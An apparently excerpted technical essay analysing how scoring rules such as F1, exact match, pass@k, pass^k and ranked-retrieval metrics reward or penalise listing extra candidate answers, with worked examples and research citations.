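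That makes the best list for one question depend on how well the system does on the others. Take the five-answer belief again:

- If the system's best overall F1 is 0.90, the threshold is 0.45 and it should leave the question blank.
- If the overall F1 is 0.50, the threshold is 0.25 and it should list A and B.
- If the overall F1 is 0.24, the threshold is 0.12 and it should list A, B and C.

A weak system should therefore list more answers than a strong one, even on a question where both assign the same probabilities to the candidate answers. Comparing list lengths would make the weak system seem less selective, although both follow the same rule.

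When an evaluation computes F1 for each label and averages over labels, a rare label counts as much as a common one. Lipton and colleagues looked at the effect on medical articles tagged with subject headings from a vocabulary of 26,853. If a classifier has lost the features that would help it recognise a rare heading, it maximises the score by attaching that heading frequently, which they call far from desirable.

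### Questions with several correct answers

For a set-answer question with correct answers $G$, the F1 of a list $L$ is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|L \cap G|}{|L|+|G|}.$$

The size of the correct set is in the denominator, which means the value of adding an item depends on how many other items are correct. So each item's individual probability of being correct is no longer enough to find the best list.

Suppose someone asks who won a certain prize in a given year. The system is certain of A and gives B, C and D a probability of 0.40 each. Two quite different beliefs fit those numbers. In one, B, C and D are a team, and either all three shared the prize with A (probability 0.40) or none did. In the other, A shared the prize with exactly one of them (0.30 for each) or with all three (0.10). The expected F1 of each list is:

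| List | B, C and D are a team | Usually one partner |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| A, B | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A, B, C | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.64 | 0.70 |

With the first belief, the system should name only A. With the second, it should name all four, although it puts the probability that two of those names are wrong at 90%.

*On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers* (Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues, 2013) gives a similar pair of beliefs, where the best list has one item under the first and is empty under the second. It also shows that the best list can omit the most likely item. In that example, one item has a probability of 0.40 but is correct only as part of a long answer, so listing it alone would score little. The best list contains only another item, which has a probability of 0.39 and is the whole answer whenever it is correct.

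Finding the best list does not require the probability of every possible set. Waegeman and colleagues prove that for $m$ candidate items, $m^2+1$ numbers are enough. One is the probability that the correct set is empty. The others are the probabilities $p_{is}$ that item $i$ is correct and the correct set has exactly $s$ members. For each possible list length $k$, their algorithm gives every item the value

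$$\Delta_{ik} = \sum_{s=1}^{m} \frac{2\,p_{is}}{s+k},$$

takes the $k$ items with the highest values, and adds those values up to get the expected F1. It then compares the results for all lengths, including the empty list. For 30 candidate items this takes 901 numbers, where a full belief would have about a billion.

An agent that wants to maximise F1 therefore needs to estimate how many items the correct answer contains, as well as how likely each item is. A common shortcut is to treat the items as independent, which makes the best list just the few most likely items. Waegeman and colleagues prove that this shortcut can lose almost the entire score in the worst case. But no method was clearly best in their experiments on real data, because the exact method requires estimating more numbers, and those estimates can be wrong.

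For long sets whose items are roughly independent, half the expected F1 is still a reasonable guide to the threshold. This matches the Pluto example, where the other eight planets were certain and Pluto was worth listing only if it was more likely than not to belong. If the agent expects an F1 of only 0.60 on a harder question, the threshold drops to about 0.30, so the agent should list many items that are more likely wrong than right. Some of the extra items in DeepSearchQA replies could be there for this reason, even though that benchmark uses F1 partly to discourage hedging.

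Under recall alone, as with Pluto, there is never a reason to stop.

### Exact match and hidden doubt

Exact match removes the reward for listing a second candidate, but also any reason to show doubt. In the five-answer example, the best reply is "A", with an expected score of 0.40. A system that gave A a probability of 0.99 would reply the same way, and so would one that gave A 0.21 and its nearest rival 0.20. The right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues found in nine of ten popular benchmarks has the same effect. The exception, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but they suspect that its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair reply containing made-up facts.

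A prompt can impose the same restriction. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) instructs the model to give one short answer, not to list guesses, and to give its best answer even if it is uncertain. That answer doesn't show how uncertain the model is, so the experiment uses a second prompt to measure this. The second prompt shows the model a proposed answer and asks whether it is correct, and the measure comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to "True" and "False".

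Training a model on single answers may make alternatives harder to recover. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on medical cases. They rewarded the first for giving a single correct diagnosis. When they drew three separate replies from it for each case, only 62% of the diagnoses were distinct. They required the second to write three different diagnoses in one reply and gave it a point for each correct one. The second version scored 0.79 on their measure of correct diagnoses per list, while the first scored 0.67 when prompted for three diagnoses.

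The format fixed the number of diagnoses at three, so this is the top-$k$ case, and training could not make the lists longer. The experiment also shows that writing a list can make its first entry less accurate, an effect the calculations leave out. On the medical cases, the model was right 50% of the time when it gave one diagnosis, but the first of three was right only 42% of the time, whichever way it had been trained. On another dataset of general questions with some of the evidence removed, the difference was at most two points.

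### Do systems follow the incentive?

The derivations assume that the system has access to its own belief, that it chooses whatever maximises its expected score, and that the grader applies the formula. Each assumption can fail, and the effect differs between scores.

Del Coz and colleagues found that their rule could lower F1 when the probabilities were inaccurate. On a dataset of 14 tumour types, the rule listed two types on average and had an F1 of 66.5, compared with 70.0 for the single guess. Across their datasets, more accurate probabilities correlated strongly with higher F1 (above 0.97 in absolute value). Part of that correlation must reflect how hard each dataset was, since they say plain accuracy would give similar results.

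Overconfidence has the opposite effect and makes lists too short. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked ten language models for their confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 0.89, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 50 percentage points. A system that assigns its first answer a probability of 0.89 has at most 0.11 left for a second, far below the half that F1 requires, so it will list only one candidate no matter how unsure it should be. Under the hit rate, the best policy is to list everything whatever the probabilities are, so a system doesn't need accurate confidence to follow it.

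The assumption that systems maximise the expected score looks weak, at least when the score is only described in the prompt. Wang and colleagues told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100 points, and let them abstain for zero. At a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only above a confidence of about 0.91. The models still answered almost every question. When the researchers afterwards applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence, all ten scored better. GPT-5-mini rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the penalty. All ten still scored below zero, the score for never answering, so their stated confidence was also too high.

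Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the two failures by giving models the probability. The main tests covered 12 versions of four small open models, under a rule that gives $t$ points for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The models should therefore answer only when their chance of being right exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.75$, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points, when it should have raised it. Even when the prompt stated the probability that a candidate answer was correct, responsiveness to the threshold was 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly.

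Larger models may do somewhat better. Moon notes that the four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they would still have scored higher by always abstaining. All of these experiments measured whether a model answers, not how many answers it lists. They suggest that describing F1 in a prompt would not by itself produce lists of the F1-optimal length, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of training.

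Graders can also change the best length by departing from the formula. F1 over words is a good example, because the best reply then depends on how the system joins its candidates. Take one-word answers and a grader that drops punctuation but keeps the word "or". A list of $n$ candidates joined by "or" has $2n-1$ words, and if one of them is correct its F1 is

$$\frac{2}{(2n-1)+1} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

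If the system joins $n$ one-word candidates with "or", the credit for a list containing the right answer is $1/n$, the same as under precision, so a second candidate never helps. If it uses commas, the list has $n$ words and the credit is $2/(n+1)$. For example, when the answer is Canberra, "Canberra or Sydney" scores 0.50 and "Canberra, Sydney" scores 0.67. A system with the five-answer belief should therefore give one answer if it writes "or" and two if it writes commas.

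A language model acting as judge may instead be inconsistent. Suppose it is meant to fail any reply with more than one candidate but passes a fraction $q$ of those that include the correct answer. The expected score of a list of two or more candidates is then $q$ times their total probability. In the example, naming A and B beats naming A alone if $q$ is above 0.57, and naming all five does so if $q$ is above 0.40. The less sure a system is of its best guess, the lower the $q$ at which the full list beats that guess alone.

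## Scores that take the best of several attempts

A system can also hedge by giving different answers across several replies to the same question. Pass@$k$ counts a question as solved if any of $k$ attempts is correct, just as a hit rate counts a list as correct if any candidate on it is correct. A system that answers "Canberra" three times and "Sydney" twice has hedged as much as one that writes "Canberra or Sydney", although each of its replies looks decisive.

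If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then pass@$k$ is $1-(1-p)^k$. The obvious way to estimate it is to substitute the observed success rate for $p$. With two passes in ten attempts and $k=5$, this gives 0.67, whereas the estimator described earlier gives 0.78. Substitution gives too low a score on average, because overestimating $p$ raises the result by less than underestimating $p$ by the same amount lowers it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which credits pass@$k$ to 2019 work by Kulal and colleagues, used the estimator described earlier to avoid this bias. That estimator is unbiased because, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains, it averages over groups of $k$ recorded attempts, each of which is a fair sample.

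### How to spread independent attempts

Suppose the attempts are independent, so the system can't see what it answered before. All it can choose is how often to give each answer. If it believes answer $i$ with probability $p_i$ and gives it with probability $q_i$, its expected score is

$$\sum_i p_i\left[1-(1-q_i)^k\right].$$

Raising $q_i$ slightly adds to the score at a rate of $k\,p_i(1-q_i)^{k-1}$. At the optimum this rate is the same for every answer in use, because otherwise the system could gain by moving some probability from one answer to another. With two possible answers, $1-q_1$ is just $q_2$, and setting the two rates equal gives

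$$\frac{q_1}{q_2} = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{1/(k-1)}.$$

A system that assigns 80% probability to Canberra and 20% to Sydney has odds of 4 to 1. At $k=5$, the odds that maximize its expected pass@5 are the fourth root of 4, or about 1.41, so it should answer "Canberra" only 59% of the time. Its expected pass@5 is then 0.976. Always answering "Canberra" would score 0.80, and answering it 80% of the time, to match the system's own probability, would score 0.934. Even a coin flip between the two cities would do better than that, at 0.969. However, with the 59% strategy, any one attempt is right only 55% of the time.

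The same calculation for the five-answer belief used earlier (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05) gives these sampling probabilities:

| $k$ | A | B | C | D | E | Chance that one attempt is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

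By $k=100$ the best policy is nearly uniform guessing, and the attempts reveal almost nothing about which answer the system favours.

Independent attempts sometimes repeat an answer, which limits how much the system can gain. The best independent policy scores 0.76 at $k=5$, while five coordinated attempts could cover all five answers and score 1. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) studies a version of pass@$k$ that allows such coordination and is therefore the same as top-$k$ accuracy on a list.

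Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, proved upper and lower bounds on the largest probability that the best policy gives to any one answer. They assume that answers the model samples more often are at least as likely to be correct as those it samples less often. Both bounds fall as the number of attempts grows, and with two answers the upper bound reduces to the formula above.

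Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, produces a similar flattening without any training. For one small code model in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A pass@100 score measured at its best temperature therefore comes from a different setting than a user would want for a single answer.

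### Trajectory prediction and the square root

Researchers who predict the movements of cars and pedestrians use a similar score. A model generates $N$ possible paths, and the minimum-over-$N$ loss is the distance from the true path to the nearest of them. In *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, Thiede and Brahma (2019) argue that a model trained on this loss learns roughly the square root of the true probability density, rescaled to integrate to one.

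Their argument divides the outcomes into small cells. If a cell has true probability $t$ and the model gives it probability $q$, about $Nq$ predictions land there, and the one nearest the true outcome is at a distance proportional to $1/(Nq)$. The expected loss is proportional to the sum of $t/q$ over the cells, which is smallest when $q$ is proportional to $\sqrt{t}$. Extra predictions in a likely region still bring the nearest one closer, so the flattening stops at the square root instead of continuing towards a uniform spread as it does under pass@$k$.

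The theorem requires a large $N$ and a differentiable density with finite support, so outcomes outside some bounded range have zero probability. The proof covers only one dimension. Thiede and Brahma note that it extends to more dimensions if the expected minimum distance falls like $1/N$, but ordinary straight-line distance falls more slowly. In $d$ dimensions, the nearest of $n$ scattered points is at a distance proportional to $n^{-1/d}$, and repeating the argument gives $q$ proportional to $t^{d/(d+1)}$. The exponent is 1/2 for $d=1$ and 2/3 for a position on a map ($d=2$), so the flattening should weaken as dimensions are added.

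Their experiments fit the square root better than this correction would suggest. In one dimension, with 256 samples from a bell curve, the best power was 0.5, as the theorem predicts. A ten-dimensional simulation also favoured a power near 0.5, although the corrected formula gives 0.91 for very large $N$. On highway data, squaring the model's predicted densities gave the best fit to where the vehicles went, but a model can also spread its predictions too widely for other reasons. On pedestrian data, squaring stopped working by the third time step. Still, the loss seems to favour predictions that are too spread out, so Thiede and Brahma advise against using it as the only measure.

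The square root does hold exactly for one task with separate answers, in which a system guesses independently until it is right. The expected number of guesses is the sum of $p_i/q_i$, which is smallest when $q_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$. *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?* (Kumar, Sunny and colleagues, 2020) gives a general result that covers this case. The system that is 80% sure of Canberra should guess Canberra two thirds of the time, which takes 1.8 guesses on average, compared with 2 if it samples in line with its belief.

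### The dispute over reinforcement learning and reasoning

Pass@$k$ at large $k$ became central to the debate over whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to reason or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had added no fundamentally new reasoning and had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

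Curves can cross like this even when two systems assign the same probabilities to answers. Suppose both give Canberra 80%. One always answers "Canberra" and scores 0.80 at every $k$. The other samples answers according to those probabilities, and scores 0.68 at $k=1$ but 0.84 at $k=2$. Training on single attempts pushes a model towards the first policy, so we should expect some loss at large $k$. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. Its pass@$k$ improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced randomness explains only part of the gap.

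The base models may also have reached some correct answers by chance. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested a base model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The model reached a pass@$k$ of 1 with 8,192 attempts, but picking one of the 30 values at random each time would solve about 97% of the problems with only 100 attempts.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics questions that the base model could solve, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 questions. They also found the same crossover in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) likewise reports valid reasoning behind most of the correct answers inspected. Luck can't be the whole explanation,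 though it could matter a great deal on problems with few possible answers.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. On this stricter score, the trained model scored higher than the base model at every $k$ up to 1,024. Another language model judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand, but the score would favour the trained model if the judge marked down messy writing.

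Dragoi and colleagues proposed reporting the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts. If $G(\tau)$ is that share, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Pass@$k$ is therefore a weighted average of these shares, and at $k=100$ about 63% of the weight falls on success rates below 1%. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training data, the base model solved 14.9% of problems in at least 20% of attempts, but only 1.1% in at least 80%. A model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, solved 22.7% and 12.0% at the same thresholds.

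Later work casts more doubt on Yue and colleagues' conclusion than on their measurements. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model could not solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others, so the total hid the gain. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems where correct solutions are rare, since training can settle on a wrong approach before the model produces a right one. The base model's pass@256 also doesn't limit what later training can reach, since *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 above the base model's by adding a teacher's guidance on the hardest problems. The guidance makes this weaker evidence about reinforcement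 learning alone, because Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model's solutions expands what a model can solve.

### Training for pass@k

Ordinary training can make a model less likely to produce a correct answer across many attempts. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to answer competition mathematics questions directly, without written reasoning. Over four passes through the data, pass@1 rose from 4.4% to 7.4% while pass@256 fell from 65.2% to 44.5%. The model had become very confident in its top answers, most of which were wrong, so further attempts mostly repeated them.

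They then trained the model to maximize the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts is correct. With written reasoning and $N=64$, this raised pass@64 from 60.9% to 64.3% but lowered pass@1 from 9.9% to 7.8%.

Reinforcement learning can use the same objective. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that this multiplies the ordinary update for each question by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is the current success rate. At $k=10$ and $p=0.5$ the multiplier is about 0.02, so training on a question almost stops once the model answers it correctly half the time. *RSPO* (2025) calls further improvement redundant at that point, since all ten attempts would fail less than once in a thousand times. But someone who sees only one reply would still get a wrong answer half the time.

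The multiplier can also make single attempts worse on questions the model already answers well. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) traces this to the extra weight the multiplier gives to questions with low success rates. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update that helps with the hard ones can undo progress on the easy ones.

These methods spread a model's answers more evenly across attempts, but they don't necessarily produce longer lists within a reply. In the multi-answer training of Puri and colleagues, however, the reward for listing $K$ candidates is equivalent to pass@$K$ when exactly one answer is correct.

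### Requiring every attempt to succeed

Evaluations of agents increasingly report the opposite score, pass^$k$, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces it to the agent benchmark τ-bench and gives the estimate for $c$ successes in $n$ attempts as

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The two scores can order models differently. *Bank-World* (2026) gave three models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting the results were:

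| Model | Solved at least once (pass@8) | Solved every time (pass^8) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 80% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 0% |
| Opus | 68% | 24% |

Opus comes last on pass@8 and first on pass^8. The models differ by at most three tasks on pass@8, so that order could easily be chance. The gap on pass^8 is less likely to be chance, since Opus solved six tasks and the others solved one or none. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to solve a task in all three attempts instead of at least one.

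Pass^$k$ removes the reward for spreading guesses but, like exact match, gives a system no reason to express doubt. When only one answer is correct, the expected score is the sum of $p_i q_i^k$, which is highest when the system always gives the answer it considers most likely. A system that is 80% sure the answer is Canberra has an expected score of 0.80 if it always answers Canberra, but only 0.26 at $k=5$ if it samples answers in proportion to its beliefs.

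### When a checker can pick out the correct attempt

Pass@$k$ is the right score when a reliable checker can find the correct attempt and failed attempts do little harm. Programming with tests is the standard case. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports that a model solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, choosing a program that passed the tests solved 77.5%, but choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token solved only 44.5%. A user without tests doesn't get that 33-point gain.

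Formal proofs are another good case, because software can check every step. Chen and colleagues trained several versions of a model to explore proofs more or less widely, then pooled their attempts. Together, these versions proved 62.2% of a set of theorems, compared with 57.0% for the conventionally trained model with the same number of attempts. A wide spread of guesses is useful here because the software discards failed proofs before anyone relies on them.

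Even a small error rate in the checker matters when correct attempts are rare. Suppose 1% of attempts are correct, and the checker passes all of them but also passes 2% of the wrong ones. The first attempt to pass is then correct only about a third of the time, although pass@$k$ computed with a perfect checker would approach 1 as $k$ grows.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that the usual estimates also assume that earlier attempts do not change the conditions for later ones. This holds when an agent reruns a program in a fresh copy of its environment. It does not hold when the agent has sent a payment to the wrong account, because a correct second attempt does not undo the first.

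## What the axioms of search evaluation say about padding

Like pass@$k$, which has no penalty for failed attempts, most scores for search engines have no penalty for wrong results at the end of a list. Search engines return ranked lists of documents, some relevant and some not, so search researchers were debating surplus items long before language models wrote answers. Their results also apply to lists of answers if we replace "relevant document" with "correct answer".

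An axiom for a score is a rule about how the score must change when the output changes in a stated way. For example, one axiom requires the score to rise when a relevant document swaps places with an irrelevant one above it. Amigó, Spina and Carrillo-de-Albornoz (2018), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Diversity Evaluation Metrics*, explain that researchers use axioms because the alternative, comparing scores with users' satisfaction, takes data they often lack. The findings may also hold only for the people and search engines in the study. A proof that a score breaks an axiom holds for every dataset, but it doesn't show that the axiom is a good one, and two of the published axioms contradict each other about padding.

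### Wrong answers at the end of a ranking

Four scores for ranked lists come up throughout this literature:

- Reciprocal rank is $1/r$ if the first correct item is in place $r$.
- Average precision takes the precision of the list down to each correct item, adds these values up, and divides by the number of correct items that exist.
- Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) gives a correct item in place $i$ a credit of $1/\log_2(i+1)$.
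- Rank-biased precision (RBP) assumes that a reader goes on from each item to the next with a fixed probability $p$, and gives a correct item in place $i$ a credit of $(1-p)\,p^{i-1}$.

Suppose one system answers the question about Australia's capital with Sydney first and Canberra second. Another gives the same two cities and adds Melbourne, Perth and Hobart.

| Score | Two cities | Five cities |
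|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DCG | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| RBP with $p=0.5$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The first four scores add up credit for correct items, and the credit for each item depends only on its position and the items above it, so items listed after Canberra don't change the score.

For an unsure system, this means that every further answer can only help. With the five-answer belief used earlier (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05), answer A alone has an expected reciprocal rank of 0.40. B adds half of 0.30, C adds a third of 0.15, and so on:

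| Expected score | A | A–B | A–C | A–D | A–E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank or average precision | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.635 |
| DCG | 0.40 | 0.589 | 0.664 | 0.707 | 0.727 |
| RBP with $p=0.5$ | 0.20 | 0.275 | 0.294 | 0.300 | 0.302 |

These scores have one advantage over the hit rate, since a system must put its most probable answer first to maximize its expected score. Padding also raises these scores less than it raises the hit rate, but the gain is largest for systems whose answers are least certain. A system that gives each of the five answers a probability of 0.20 raises its expected reciprocal rank from 0.20 to 0.457 by listing them all. A system that gives its first answer a probability of 0.99 can gain at most 0.005.

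### Moffat's seven properties

Moffat (2013), in *Seven Numeric Properties of Effectiveness Metrics*, sorted 13 scores by the properties they have:

| Property | What it requires | A score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | Scores stay within a fixed range, usually 0 to 1 | DCG |
| Monotonicity | Extending a ranking never lowers its score | Precision |
| Convergence | Replacing a listed item with a more relevant one from outside the list raises the score | Reciprocal rank |
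| Top-weightedness | Moving a more relevant item above a less relevant one raises the score | Recall |
| Localization | The listed items are enough to compute the score | Average precision |
| Completeness | The score exists even if nothing relevant exists | Recall |
| Realizability | A perfect score is possible at any list length, provided that something relevant exists | RBP |

No score can have all seven properties. Suppose a question has three correct answers and a system lists one of them. By monotonicity, adding a wrong answer can't lower the score. By convergence, replacing that wrong answer with a correct one must raise it. The one-item list therefore scored below the maximum, but realizability requires that a one-item list can reach it. RBP has every property except realizability.

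Padding never lowers a monotonic score, but some scores that aren't monotonic don't discourage padding either. In Moffat's example, adding an irrelevant document to the end of a ranking of five relevant ones lowers precision from 1 to 0.83. This assumes that the evaluator divides by the length of the list. Many evaluations instead fix a depth $k$ and divide by $k$ however many items the system returned. At a depth of five, the two-city list and the five-city list both have a precision of 1/5.

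Normalized DCG, which divides DCG by the best value possible for the query, falls from 1 to 0.89 in the same example. It falls because Moffat assumes that more than five relevant documents exist, so the list could have included another one. Once a list is at least as long as the set of correct answers, the divisor stops growing, and adding wrong answers to the end doesn't lower the score. On a question with one correct answer, this holds for every position after the first.

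### Readers who can stop and readers who can't

The natural case for monotonicity is that a reader can stop at any point, so items further down do no harm. Moffat describes reciprocal rank as the score for someone who reads down the list until they find something useful. In the five-answer example, such a reader checks 2.1 answers on average. They reach D and E only when A, B and C have failed, and by then they presumably want more suggestions.

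This works if the reader recognises the correct answer. Someone looking for a particular web page usually will, but someone who asks for the capital of Australia probably can't pick Canberra out of five cities, or they wouldn't need to ask. It also fails when somebody acts on the whole output. If the output lists five answers, a clinic that orders a test for every listed diagnosis orders five tests every time, and a program that copies the list into a database stores at least four false entries.

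Moffat gives a different reason for wanting monotonicity: it makes a reported score a lower bound. Human judges can rarely check every document in a long ranking, and if they later check more of the list, a monotone score cannot fall. This matters for a collection of a million articles, but much less for a single-answer question where the grader checks every candidate. Monotonicity does give some protection to systems that find correct items missing from the reference list.

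### Axioms that penalise noise

Amigó, Spina and Carrillo-de-Albornoz adopt the opposite rule, which they call the confidence constraint. If $Q$ is the score and $w$ is a wrong item, then

$$Q(L) > Q(L, w).$$

Adding a wrong item at the end must lower the score, whereas monotonicity says that it never may. Their argument is that the point at which a system stops returning results affects its users too. Reciprocal rank, average precision, normalized DCG, RBP and precision at a fixed depth all break the constraint. An existing score called Expected Utility satisfies it by subtracting a cost for every document. Amigó and colleagues use the same device in a new score, Rank-Biased Utility. For a query with only one aspect, it is

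$$\text{RBU}(L) = \sum_{i=1}^{|L|} p^i\left(r_i\prod_{j<i}(1-r_j) - e\right),$$

where $r_i$ is the chance that item $i$ satisfies the reader and $e$ is the effort of inspecting an item.

On a single-answer question, the first term in the brackets is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest. An answer with probability $b$ of being correct therefore changes the expected score by $p^i(b-e)$, so it is worth listing if $b$ is greater than $e$. With $e=0.12$, the best list in the example is A, B and C. With $e=0.001$, one of the values that Amigó and colleagues tried, the best list is all five answers, and any other guess with a better than one-in-a-thousand chance would also be worth adding. The score satisfies the confidence constraint with both values of $e$, because the constraint only requires that a wrong item lower the score by some amount.

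The constraint also concerns an item known to be wrong, while a system that pads adds an item that might be right. A wrong answer always lowers the F1 of a list that contains a correct one, yet in the five-answer example it is still worth listing B as well as A under F1. We can use this kind of axiom to check whether a score penalizes surplus items after the fact, but how many a system should risk adding depends on the size of the penalty.

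F1 breaks even this weak rule when a list contains nothing correct. "Sydney" and "Sydney, Melbourne, Perth" both score 0. *A comparison of filtering evaluation metrics based on formal constraints* (Amigó, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2019) discusses this failure for document filtering, where a system keeps or discards each document in a stream. It starts from Sebastiani's axiom of strict monotonicity, under which moving any item into its correct class must raise the score. Despite the similar name, strict monotonicity conflicts with Moffat's monotonicity, because it requires the score to rise when a wrong item is dropped.

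They repair F1 by adding one to each of the four counts behind it (correct and wrong items, kept and discarded). If the list contains $h$ correct answers, the smoothed score is

$$\frac{2(h+1)}{|L|+|G|+4}.$$

"Sydney" now scores 0.33 and the three wrong cities score 0.25, as the axiom requires. But in the five-answer example, the expected score is 0.467 for A alone, 0.486 for A and B, and 0.463 for A, B and C, so adding a second answer still raises the expected score.

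### What a random list should score

Amigó and colleagues compared filtering scores on the outputs of real systems and found that they disagreed most about outputs unrelated to the truth, such as keeping every document or a random selection. This is padding in its purest form, since the extra items carry no information. Suppose there are 100 candidates, of which 10 are correct, and a system picks some at random. The table gives expected values for F1, for a utility score that awards $\alpha$ points per correct item and subtracts one per wrong item, and for macro-averaged accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on correct and on wrong candidates:

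| Items listed | F1 | Utility, $\alpha=1$ | Utility, $\alpha=10$ | Macro-averaged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.10 | −8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.17 | −40 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.18 | −80 | 10 | 0.5 |

Amigó and colleagues show that a score can follow at most one of these three patterns, and that nearly every score they examined follows one. F1 always rises with the size of a random list. Utility rises or falls depending on $\alpha$, and macro-averaged accuracy stays the same.

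They don't regard the pattern of F1 as a mistake. Their example is a system that finds posts about the telecoms company Orange among posts about fruit and colours. If public relations staff read the results to catch threats to the company's reputation, receiving every post gives them a lot of extra work, but receiving none stops them from doing their job. If a competitor uses the same results to send advertisements, each wrong post costs money, and utility fits better. If an analyst uses them to estimate how often people mention the company, every random list is equally useless. The task is the same in all three cases but the suitable measure differs, so a benchmark author also has to know how the list will be used.

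### Credit for stopping in time

Liu, Moffat and colleagues (2016), in *Quit While Ahead*, proposed a way to keep the familiar scores but give credit for ending a list in the right place. They put an imaginary item, the terminal document, after the last real one. Its value $r_t$ is the share of the correct answers that the list has already found, or 1 if the question has no correct answer. For RBP, every place after the end of a list of length $d$ gets this value:

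$$\text{RBP}' = (1-p)\sum_{i=1}^{d} r_i\,p^{i-1} + r_t\,p^d.$$

In the question about Australia, with $p=0.5$, "Canberra" alone scores 0.5 for the answer. The list is then complete, so $r_t=1$ and the remaining weight of 0.5 also counts, for a total of 1. "Canberra, Sydney" scores 0.5 for the answer but only 0.25 for the ending, for a total of 0.75. Adding three more wrong cities lowers the total to 0.53. Ordinary RBP gives all three lists 0.5.

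Liu and colleagues adjust the other scores in a similar way, but the effect on padding varies a great deal. With the five-answer belief, the expected adjusted scores are:

| Adjusted score | A | A–B | A–C | A–D | A–E | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.635 | 5 |
| Normalized DCG | 0.40 | 0.576 | 0.632 | 0.659 | 0.664 | 5 |
| Average precision | 0.40 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.503 | 0.484 | 3 |
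| RBP with $p=0.5$ | 0.40 | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.359 | 0.333 | 2 |

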